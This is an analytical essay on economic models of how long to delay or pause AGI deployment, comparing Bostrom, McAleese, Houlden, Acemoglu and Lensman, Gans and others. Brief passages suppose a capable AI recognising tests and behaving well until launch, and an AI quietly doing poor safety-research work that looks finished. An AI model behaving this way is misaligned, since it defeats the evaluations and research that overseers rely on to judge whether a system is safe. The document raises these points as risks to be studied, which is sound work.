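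In the online discussion, another critic objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The 97% limit does imply this. A potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing them all would fall within the limit in any century. Even with smaller risks, if ten generations in a row each took a 10% risk of extinction for their own benefit, humanity would have only a 35% chance of surviving. A defender could answer that AGI is a single gamble that needn't be repeated once it succeeds, which would address the worry about repetition but wouldn't justify the first generation in taking the potion.

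Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible position. He also argued that governments already give most weight to people alive today. They spend far more on services for current citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, leave large debts to later generations, and care relatively little even about living people abroad.

The critic accepted that governments care less about future people, but denied that they care nothing. Plans for nuclear waste cover hundreds of years, and almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if all the living could expect happy lives. This seems right, and it matters because a small amount of concern changes the answer a good deal. Suppose someone thinks extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive, but doesn't accept Bostrom's astronomical numbers:

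| How bad extinction is, compared with eight billion deaths | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.75 percentage points |
| Twice as bad | 0.38 |
| Ten times as bad | 0.075 |
| A thousand times as bad | 0.00075 |

These figures assume that AGI would have saved everyone who dies during the year, so they overstate the harm of waiting. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad would narrowly approve the trade Barnett rejects, a ten-year delay in exchange for a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk.

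### Who among the living gains from speed

Averages hide large conflicts between people's interests. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable as the people with the most to gain from an early launch. Suppose the launch carries a 10% risk of extinction, and a patient has a 10% chance of dying within the year. Even if waiting a year removed the extinction risk entirely, it would not improve the patient's odds of living to see a successful AGI. A healthy 20-year-old, who has less than a 0.1% chance of dying this year, should be glad to wait a year if that cut the extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

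Poor people have less to lose and more to gain, provided that the benefits reach them. Bostrom finds that this holds even though they tend to be younger, which might give them more time to wait. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap in remaining life expectancy is smaller, because populations in poor countries are younger, but it doesn't close.

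These conclusions are about narrow self-interest, and many people would not vote on that basis. A grandmother may prefer a later date for AGI for her grandchildren's sake, while they may prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

Prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. $100 does more good for a poor person than a rich one, but a prioritarian would favour the poor person even if both would benefit equally. Suppose an early launch would give the sick five units of well-being and take eight from the healthy. Society should wait if everyone's well-being counts equally, but launch if benefits to the sick count double, because their gain then counts as ten. Bostrom concludes that priority for the worse-off generally favours an earlier date.

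But that depends on who is worse off, and age makes this hard to decide. An 80-year-old is worse off in having few years left, while a 20-year-old has had fewer years so far and would lose the most if a launch went wrong. Bostrom rejects counting years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and their claims to it seem equal, although one has lived twice as long. Comparing whole lifespans gives them equal claims. In rich countries, this method also gives slightly more weight to the old, because today's children can expect to live longer than people now around 80.

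The "full cup" view favours a later date. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living far beyond 70 adds little. If so, most of the 1,400 years are worth very little, and the main reason to risk a launch has to be that it would make life better. Since the old have already had a full life and the young could lose theirs in a failed launch, giving priority to the worse-off then means giving priority to the young, who have time to wait.

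Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. If AI restored people's health and their friends lived on too, a 71st year could be as good as a 31st. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, even when ill, but much weaker evidence about the value of a fifth or a tenth century of life. Such later centuries provide most of the gain in the calculation that allows a 97% risk. Someone can reject a limit of 70 years and still think that a young person with 60 good years ahead should not risk them for a thousand more.

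## Waiting for AI to become safer

If researchers are making AI safer, each year of delay lowers the one-time risk p of a launch. But during that year people still die of ordinary causes, and a nuclear war or an engineered virus could destroy humanity. A planner should keep waiting as long as the fall in launch risk is worth more than what people lose in the meantime. How long to wait therefore depends on how fast safety improves and which other dangers the planner counts.

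### The danger to humanity while it waits

Binder's 2021 model, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarises, has only two dangers: the launch itself and a yearly chance, λ (lambda), that something else wipes out humanity before the launch. A successful launch ends the second danger, because a superintelligence could protect people from it.

Safety improves at the rate r, so a year of waiting lowers the launch risk by about r × p. It also carries a λ chance of extinction, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is λ × (1 − p). Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the risk at which humanity should launch:

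p = λ / (λ + r)

If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, its continuous rate of decline, r, is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is just under 1%. If safety stops improving and the background risk never goes away, humanity should launch at any risk below 100%, because a constant yearly risk is eventually fatal.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. At that pace, solving the problem would take about 50 years. Although the easy problems would be solved first, he expected progress to stay roughly steady because more researchers would join the field and the AI they experimented on would become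 more like the final system.

For the other dangers, McAleese used estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics together add about 0.003% of risk a year, some 300 times less than a year of alignment research would remove. New technologies, such as engineered viruses, are a much larger threat, at about 8% over the century. McAleese thinks this threat might justify hurrying, since an aligned superintelligence could help humanity survive it.

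But 8% a century is about 0.08% a year if spread evenly, a twelfth of the yearly gain from research. This risk would justify hurrying only if the new technologies were far more dangerous than Ord thought, or alignment research far less productive than McAleese guessed. Governments could also slow down the other dangerous technologies along with AI, as McAleese prefers.

### Bostrom's model for people alive today

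For anyone alive now, ordinary death is a much bigger danger than an asteroid or a nuclear war. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who already exist, and so replaces humanity's yearly chance of extinction with a person's yearly chance of dying. Bostrom assumes that:

- without AI, people have 40 years left on average, so the yearly death rate m0 is 1/40, or 0.025
- after a successful launch they have 1,400 years, so the death rate m1 is 1/1,400, or 0.000714
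- the launch risk starts at p0 and falls to p0·exp(−rt) after t years of waiting.

A launch at risk p gives each person an average of (1 − p)/m1 further years. Suppose society waits one more year. Each person gets a year of ordinary life, and the lower launch risk adds about r × p/m1 years. But a share m0 of people die during the wait and lose the (1 − p)/m1 years that a launch would have given them. At the best launch date the gains equal the loss:

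1 + r × p/m1 = m0 × (1 − p)/m1

Solving for p gives

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

This is Binder's formula with a death rate in place of λ and a small correction for the years people live before the launch. Society should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to this level. The time it takes to get there is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, society should launch at once.

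If the risk falls by 10% a year, the launch level is 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or about 19%. A starting risk of 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far, and a starting risk of 20% takes eight months. If the starting risk is 5%, society should launch now. At the launch level, waiting another year would cut the risk by just under two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the loss from waiting is also about 2%.

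| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

It is worth waiting only briefly both when safety improves very fast and when it hardly improves at all. Fast progress removes most of the risk within a couple of years, while slow progress reduces it too little to justify the deaths during the wait. From a starting risk of 50%, the longest worthwhile wait is about 9.6 years, when safety improves by about 7.5% a year. Below 2.3% a year, waiting isn't worthwhile. Society launches at a risk of 1% when progress is fast, but at 50% when it is very slow.

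### How many people die during the wait

Bostrom assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, which is too high for the near future. He gets this rate by treating a person as being as likely to die next year as in any later year. About 0.75% of people now die each year, and most people alive today will die decades from now. In his model, 21% of people die during a 9.4-year wait, compared with about 7% at today's rate.

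The choice of launch date depends on the death rate at the time rather than the lifetime average. Using a death rate of 0.75% in the formula lowers the launch level from 19% to 6%. The wait from a 50% starting risk then grows from 9.4 years to 20 years, and the wait from a 20% starting risk grows from eight months to 11 years. Both new waits are somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. A starting risk of 5% still means launching now.

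The same formula covers all the dangers discussed so far. These are the results for a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year:

| Danger during the wait | Yearly rate | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from natural causes, war or environmental damage | 0.003% | 0.03% | 71 years |
| Extinction from new technologies | 0.08% | 0.8% | 40 years |
| Ordinary death, at today's rate | 0.75% | 6% | 20 years |
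| Ordinary death, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% | 9.4 years |

In the first two rows, delay counts as harmless unless humanity dies out, so they suit someone who cares mostly about future generations. Even someone who cares only about people alive today would wait about twice as long as Bostrom's basic model implies.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then changes the assumptions one at a time. For safety that improves by 10% a year, the waits become:

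| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life after AGI twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And diminishing value of extra years | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes people more careful, because a launch risks the next few decades of their lives for later centuries, and discounting removes most of the value of those centuries. In the formula, ρ appears alongside r and m0 in the denominator, which lowers the launch level to 15%.

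The effect is much larger when safety isn't improving. At ρ = 3%, the highest risk at which launching beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait is 142 years. By then 97% of the people the model is meant to serve would be dead, so waiting that long amounts to deciding that they should never see AGI.

If AGI also makes each year of life better, people lose more by waiting. This shortens the justified wait only up to a point, because people must survive the launch to benefit. With a 3% discount rate and a 50% starting risk, even an infinitely good future would justify waiting about three and a half years while the risk falls.

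Better lives after AGI also reverse the effect of discounting. If life after AGI is no better than life now, raising ρ from zero to 3% lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If it is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 9.2 years to 6.7, because an impatient person wants the better life to start sooner.

The last row allows for people who value their first extra decades more than their later centuries. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom captures this with a curvature parameter for years of life, separate from the γ for consumption, and takes a value of 0.26 from research in health economics. Ignoring discounting, 1,400 years are then worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. This adds less than two years to any of the waits in the table. However, the 0.26 comes from studies of ordinary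 lifespans, and nobody knows how people would value a tenth century of life.

With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the death rate matters more than any of these changes. They do make it matter less, since a 3% discount rate is larger than either death rate. With discounting and a life twice as good, using today's death rate lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 11 years.

### Working on a finished system

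Safety research will probably speed up once AGI exists. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. After that, they can examine the AGI itself, run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

He divides the time after AGI becomes available into four stages. In one set of assumptions, the launch risk falls at these rates:

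- 70% a year for the first 0.3 years
- 25% a year for the next year
- 5% a year for the next five years
- 2% a year after that.

A risk of 50% falls to 35% in less than four months, to 26% after 1.3 years and to 20% after 6.3 years. The best pause is 1.3 years, which uses up both of the fast stages. With a starting risk of 5% the best pause is less than four months, and with 80% it is 6.3 years. (These cases include the 3% discount rate, the better lives and the curvature.)

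The exact lengths mean little, since 1.3 and 6.3 years are just the points at which Bostrom assumes progress slows. If the fast stages lasted three years, the best pause could easily be three years. More generally, a planner should keep working while progress is fast and consider launching when it slows.

The windfall also gives society a reason to reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI is five years away, the launch risk is 50%, and research on weaker systems lowers it by 5% a year. If the planner could have AGI immediately, the best choice in Bostrom's model would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that society should develop AGI quickly and then take time before putting it to full use. Häggström regards the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent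 in present circumstances.

The first half of the slogan depends heavily on the death rate. In this example, the fast route leads to a launch after 1.3 years at a risk of 26%. The slow route leads to one after 6.3 years at 20%. The chances that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch are:

| Death rate during the wait | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year (Bostrom) | 72% | 68% |
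| 0.75% a year (today's rate) | 73% | 76% |

At today's death rate, the slow route is better. Adding the 3% discount rate and a life twice as good makes the fast route better again, but only by about 1%. The argument for pausing after AGI exists is much more robust, because 1.3 years of work removes nearly half the risk whichever death rate is right.

Both routes assume that a finished system is harmless until someone launches it. Lifland and colleagues stress the dangers of unreleased systems. If those dangers are serious, the time between building AGI and launching it is less safe than Bostrom's model implies, and hurrying to build AGI is also less safe.

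### If the death rate changes

AI short of AGI could change how many people die during a pause. If medicine cut the death rate to the level Bostrom expects after AGI, the best pause in the example with AGI available and a starting risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate, and to 14.9 years at 1.5%. But terrorists with AI-designed viruses or a war over AI could raise the death rate. If it doubled, the best pause with a starting risk of 20% would shrink from 1.3 years to about six and a half months.

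The cures wouldn't have to be ready when the pause began. If people became confident that treatments due within five years would slow age-related decline by 90%, most could expect to live through a much longer wait. In Bostrom's example, waiting 50 years would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

A critic discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online complained that Bostrom models AI safety in great detail but never estimates how likely better longevity medicine is. The complaint is fair because the argument for hurrying rests on the claim that people will die without AGI. Bostrom accepts that such medicine would make the best wait longer, but thinks progress so far has been slow. He adds that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come late.

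### Tests instead of a fixed date

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers a planner who doesn't know the launch risk and thinks that, when AGI arrives, it is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has lowered its risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk at that moment.

When safety improves at 70% a year, the first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. The planner's estimate then drops to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails. A single pass can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but repeated failures soon reveal a very dangerous system.

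With tests, the planner no longer needs a date. A better plan is a rule for launching when the evidence is good enough and continuing to work when it isn't. Compared with the best fixed pause, this can make the average wait longer or shorter:

| Progress after the two fast stages | Average wait, no tests | Average wait, tests | Average launch risk, no tests | Average launch risk, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
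| 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |

In the second case the average risk goes up, but people are still better off because safer systems can now be launched sooner than dangerous ones. Tests raise expected utility by 3.6% in the first case and 3.0% in the second. Bostrom says these gains are small partly because he assumes the tests are rare and weak. He also points out that tests are worthless if the people in charge would launch regardless of the result.

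The model assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. A sufficiently capable system might recognise a test and behave well until after the launch. If every system passed for that reason, the planner would still lower the estimate from 40% to 24% after the first test, even though the test had revealed nothing. A bad test can therefore be worse than no test, because each further pass would make the planner more confident and lead to an earlier launch.

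### Pausing an AI that people can switch off

In Bostrom's analysis a launch can't be undone, but Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's analysis covers whether to pause when people can use AI for some years and then stop. Waiting then lowers δ, the annual risk that people face while the AI is running. Houlden assumes that the economy grows by 30% a year with AI and 2% without it, and that δ is 1% before any pause.

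Houlden first modelled a six-month pause that cut δ to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised the value of the future by up to 3.27%, but only when utility was not very curved and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut δ to 0.9%. In the other cases, it slightly reduced that value because it delayed growth.

He then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with δ falling at 10% or 20% a year. At 10%, a five-year pause lowers δ from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. In corrected results that Houlden added in August 2025, some pauses are worthwhile when utility is more sharply curved. In the original results, the best choice in this case was not to pause, because the code had stopped at a local optimum, a choice better than those close to it but not the best overall.

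The difference can be considerable. Take γ = 2, a 2% discount rate and a δ that falls at 10% a year:

| Plan | Annual risk when AI starts | Years of use | Total risk | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never use AI | – | 0 | 0 | 325 |
| Use AI now | 1% | 2.4 | 2.4% | 329 |
| Pause 15 years, then use AI | 0.22% | 6.3 | 1.4% | 332 |

The best pause in this case is about fifteen years. It nearly doubles the gain from AI, although the gain is small either way. Even a six-month pause helps very slightly, so Houlden's results for short pauses may also need correcting.

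Someone with sharply curved utility has good reason to wait for safer AI, because they gain little from getting rich a few years earlier and have a great deal to lose if the AI is dangerous.

### Does waiting make AI safer?

All these models take the rate of safety progress as given, but nobody has measured it. Researchers can count how often an AI system deceives its users or breaks out of a test environment, but they can't observe the probability that a future superintelligence would kill everyone. They therefore can't tell whether that probability fell by 10% last year, fell by 1%, stayed the same or even rose. If companies keep making AI more powerful during the wait, the system they eventually launch could be more dangerous than today's, despite better safety methods.

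The shape of safety progress matters as well as its speed. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year, as McAleese guessed. With Bostrom's death rate, society should launch AGI immediately, because the deaths during a year's wait outweigh the one-point fall in risk. At today's lower death rate, the fall in risk outweighs the deaths, and society should wait for decades.

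A planner doesn't need to be certain that waiting will help. Suppose the launch risk is 50%, and safety will either improve by 10% a year or not improve at all. The planner can launch now or wait 9.4 years. The chances that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch are:

| Death rate during the wait | Launch now | Wait, and safety improves | Wait, and it doesn't | Confidence in progress needed to wait |
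|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 50% | 64% | 40% | 42% |
| 0.75% a year | 50% | 76% | 47% | 12% |

When the starting risk is high, waiting ten years for safety research that fails does little harm at today's death rate, compared with launching at a risk that the research would have greatly reduced. Someone who thinks the research has only a one-in-five chance of working should still wait. If the starting risk is only 5%, waiting does more harm than good, because even complete success could save only five people in a hundred, while nearly seven would die during the wait.

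There are some reasons to expect progress. Researchers can now study misbehaviour in current models, as Amodei points out, and AI has already sped up AI research at Anthropic. If AI sped up safety research as much, a year of waiting could soon bring as much progress as several of the years McAleese had in mind. But progress on today's models may not carry over to much more advanced systems, where Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear.

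AI may also help safety research less than it helps other research. Safety researchers sometimes need to build and study models that deceive people. A model trained to refuse harmful requests might refuse to help with this work or do it badly.

An open refusal would do limited damage, because researchers would know the work was unfinished. Poor work that looked finished would be worse, because they might rely on it.

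This possibility matters most for Bostrom's safety windfall, which relies partly on AGI helping to make itself safe. Suppose poor work by the AI halved r, the rate of safety progress, throughout the two fast stages. After 1.3 years the launch risk would have fallen from 50% to only 36%, instead of 26%. If nobody noticed, the planner would launch on schedule, believing the risk was 26%.

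## Waiting to learn whether AI is harmful

A delay can be useful even if nobody makes AI any safer during it. Suppose AGI is either harmless or deadly, and nobody yet knows which. More research wouldn't change the answer, but it might reveal it, and society could then launch a harmless AGI or refuse a deadly one. (In Bostrom's testing model, researchers improve the system and learn about it at the same time.)

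In the earlier example with a 30% risk of extinction, launching now was worth 560, pausing for ten years and then launching was worth 564, and never launching was worth 600. But if society learns for certain during the ten years whether AGI is deadly, the pause is worth 727, because society then launches AGI only if it is harmless and otherwise carries on as before.

### Keeping a choice open

Economists developed this idea in the 1970s for decisions about nature. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The value of the farmland is known, but the forest may contain valuable genetic information. A simple analysis compares the value of the farmland with the average value of the forest. This undervalues waiting, because the government can clear the forest later if it turns out to be worth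 little, but can't restore it once it's cleared.

Waiting has extra value only if the outcome is uncertain, the choice is irreversible, and new information arrives in the meantime.

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out that the possibility of learning always strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible choice, but that acting now can still be best. In the AGI example, finding out for certain whether AGI is deadly is worth a wait of up to 17 years if the chance that it is deadly is 5%, but only about three years if the chance is 1%.

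Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it couldn't recover but allows warming it may never be able to undo. Similarly, people whom AGI could have saved may die while society studies it.

### Adopting AI one sector at a time

Two MIT economists, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Their model, which first circulated in 2023, works as follows:

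- Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one. The new one improves faster.
- With probability μ (mu), the new technology will cause a disaster at some unknown date. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a yearly rate h.
- After a disaster, each sector still using the new technology suffers damage every year equal to D times what it produces. D differs between sectors.
- A sector that was using the new technology when the disaster struck can't go back to the old one with probability η (eta).

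(Acemoglu and Lensman write λ for h and δ for D, but those letters have other meanings here.)

As the years pass without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming. If μ starts at 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, μ falls to 13% after ten years without one, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40.

Let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, and let gO and gN be their growth rates. When D is at least 1, the sector should adopt the new technology once

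N − O > μ × h × η × [O/(ρ − gO) + (D − 1) × N/(ρ − gN)]

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μ × h × η is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector unable to switch back. The term in square brackets is the total loss if that happens, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which damage exceeds the output of the new technology.

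In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman get the 20% by doubling the existential risk of about 10% that AI researchers gave in a survey, to cover lesser harms. They set the average arrival time at 20 years, so h is 5%, and assume that half the sectors could not switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows by 2% a year, and both technologies start out equally productive.

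Consider a sector with D = 3 when the new technology grows by 2.6% a year. After 20 years, switching would raise its output by 13%. The sector would also have a 0.2% chance that year of being trapped by a disaster, which would make it lose about 211 years' output. The expected loss is therefore 44% of a year's output, more than the gain, so the sector should wait. It should switch after about 35 years, when the gain and the expected loss are both about 23%.

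| Damage, as a multiple of the sector's output | Year of adoption, 2.6% growth | Year of adoption, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 35 | 48 |
| 5 | 43 | 59 |

For the last row, Acemoglu and Lensman report about 40 years and almost 60 years until full adoption. Adoption starts slowly because the least harmful uses come first, and the planner accepts the most harmful ones only once a disaster has become very unlikely.

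The delay comes partly from the need to learn whether the technology is harmful and partly from the fact that it is no better than the old one at first, which leaves little reason to hurry. If it were 50% more productive from the beginning, full adoption at 2.6% growth would take 29 years instead of 43. The assumed 20-year arrival time for a disaster affects the delay even more. If a disaster would usually become apparent within two years, full adoption would take only about 12 years, because a few years without one would be much stronger evidence that the technology is safe.

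### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

In the table, faster improvement makes earlier adoption worthwhile only in the least harmful sector. In the others, two effects favor waiting. Damage grows along with the technology, so a faster-growing technology does more harm to those who can't give it up. And when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

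The size of the first effect depends on the gap between the growth rate and the discount rate. With a 4% discount rate, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 71 times its current yearly amount. At 3.8% growth, the multiple is 500. As growth approaches 4%, the present value rises without limit and the planner stops adopting the technology altogether.

This makes the 60-year figure fragile. The planner in the model is risk-neutral, so losing a dollar matters just as much to people who have become a hundred times richer. If extra consumption loses value as people get richer, distant damage counts for less and the effect shrinks. The model also can't handle the 10% growth that Jones assumes, because growth has to stay below the discount rate. When damage is smaller than a sector's output, the result reverses and faster growth speeds up adoption. The case for adopting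 the most dangerous uses last is much more robust than any of the dates.

### What private companies wait for

A company weighs the same gains and losses as the planner but ignores some of the harm to other people, so it adopts AI too early. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that firms count only the square root of D. Firms in a sector where the damage is five times output then act as if it were 2.2 times output. With 2.6% growth, full adoption comes after about 31 years instead of 43, and with 3.8% growth, after 40 instead of 59.

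Companies may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI that fills social media with disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, which would then be among the first to use it. A uniform tax on AI use would slow adoption everywhere without changing this order. A tax set separately for each sector would solve the problem, but the government would need to know a great deal about each one.

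Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors where AI could do little damage may use it freely, while the rest must wait until a set date. They prove that when companies ignore part of the harm, some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation. Regulators still have to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

Developers can also choose to wait. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, model a developer that pays for research every year and decides when to bring AGI to market. Its expected profit can jump after a breakthrough or drop after a backlash, such as new regulation. The developer launches only when expected profit exceeds costs by a margin, since launching gives up the chance of a better product later. Better commercial prospects can bring the launch forward even if the product is imperfect and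 perhaps unsafe. A company may therefore wait for years and still launch too soon for everyone else, because it is waiting to learn whether AGI will be profitable.

This problem is worse when the developer knows more than the regulator. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), the developer learns about the dangers as it works, and the regulator doesn't know what it has learned. Suppose AI would bring a benefit of 1 whether or not it is harmful, but harmful AI would also do damage of 3, half of which falls on the developer. Society is better off stopping if the chance of harm is above 33%, but the developer carries on until it reaches 67%. Months without a disaster might lower the developer's estimate to 60%, and it would then continue even though society would be better off if it stopped.

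Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". They find that a tax on each further step of research can fail badly, because the developer may always be just optimistic enough to pay it. The best protection is a hard limit, with no extra tax on research below it. Regulators can raise the limit as they learn more, but only based on their own evidence. This is a good argument for giving inspectors direct access to AI systems, since otherwise the limit would depend on what developers chose to tell regulators.

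### If harms appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a disaster at the same speed no matter how many sectors use AI. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this "lab learning". His paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) instead assumes that people discover harms only by using AI, and discover them faster the more they use it, so they learn nothing by waiting.

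Gans uses a model with two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit b in each period and, with probability μ, also does damage d, which is larger than b. The discount factor β (beta) is the weight on the second period. If people use AI fully in the first period, they find out whether it is harmful, and if they can reverse course they then stop. The expected value of trying it is

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b

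The first two terms are the average result of the trial, and the last is the later benefit if AI proves harmless. Trying AI is worthwhile when

μ < (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

(The January 2024 draft prints d − βb in the denominator, but the formula for expected value gives d + βb.)

Let b = 1, d = 3 and β = 0.9. If society could never learn whether AI is harmful, it should use AI only when the chance of harm was below 33%. If using AI reveals whether it is harmful, the limit rises to 49%. At a 40% chance of harm, using AI to find out loses 0.2 on average but brings an expected later gain of 0.54. If laboratory tests could show the same thing, society would do better to wait for the results and get the 0.54 without losing the 0.2.

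When people can't reduce their use of AI later, they should be more careful. If the chance of discovering harm equals the share x of the economy that uses AI, the best share to start with is

x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / [2βμ(d − b)]

with a maximum of 1. If the expected value at that share is negative, society shouldn't start. The table gives the best share to start with under each assumption. In the last two columns, one period of waiting reveals the answer for certain.

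| Chance that AI is harmful | Learn by use, reversible | Learn by use, irreversible | Learn by waiting, reversible | Learn by waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 59% | 100% | 0 |
| 35% | 100% | 46% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If AI has a 35% chance of being harmful, society loses on average from using it. But if using AI is the only way to learn whether it is harmful, society should still start by using it in nearly half the economy, even if it can't undo that adoption later.

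Economists had a similar dispute in the 1980s about developing wild land. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that the case for some development is stronger if only development brings information. But they asked whether development is the only source of information in practice, and how much development would be needed to get it. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, whereas biologists can study a plant's medicinal uses without anyone clearing the forest.

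The value of a trial depends heavily on how much use is needed to reveal whether AI is harmful. At a 40% chance of harm, a trial in a tenth of the economy that was enough to reveal the answer would be worth 0.52 if people could reverse it and 0.45 if they couldn't, compared with 0.34 and nothing in Gans's version. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies, which can pay for a limited pilot before deciding whether to rebuild their operations around AI. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) proposes more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, rather than a pause.

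Small trials are best at detecting direct effects. A laboratory can test whether a medical AI misreads scans, but it can't easily find out how a whole generation of students will respond to AI that writes essays. They might lose the motivation to learn, or they might learn more by using the AI as a personal tutor. A new social media algorithm may also seem harmless until millions of people use it.

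History gives some support to both sides. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) recounts how leaded petrol and the refrigerant freon came into wide use before governments decided that they did more harm than good and pushed industry towards substitutes. Nuclear power was harder to redirect. Heavy-water reactors were initially cheaper to run and probably safer, but the US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, and private companies followed. Later safety concerns halted new nuclear plants rather than prompting a switch to heavy-water reactors. Gans concludes that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than banning a technology beforehand. That approach would fail if AI killed everyone, because nobody would be left to claim compensation.

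### When the first bad signal may be the last

The argument for learning by use fails if the harm is extinction. If AI kills everyone, no one is left to stop using it, and if it doesn't, people have no reason to stop, so being able to stop later makes no difference.

Survival is also very weak evidence about small risks. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to carry no risk or the 1% annual risk in Jones's example. After ten years of use without a catastrophe, they should still give the 1% risk a probability of 47.5%, down from 50%.

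Acemoglu and Lensman's model doesn't fit extinction well either. Their planner grows more confident that AI is safe with each year that passes without a disaster, but if nobody has launched AGI, a decade without a disaster is no evidence that launching it would be safe. Researchers would have to find that evidence another way. Gradual adoption also limits the damage only if the harm stays in the sectors that use AI, and a superintelligence built by one company could kill people in every sector.

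Using AI can still help if a deadly AI is likely to cause a smaller accident first. Suppose again that AGI has a 30% chance of being deadly, and that society tries it on a small scale, then launches it fully unless something goes wrong. If we ignore the time this takes and any false alarms, the plan is better than never launching as long as at least 22% of deadly systems would prove dangerous in a trial that people survive. That is a modest requirement for clumsy systems, but it may be too much to expect of a system that can recognise a trial and behave well until it is over.

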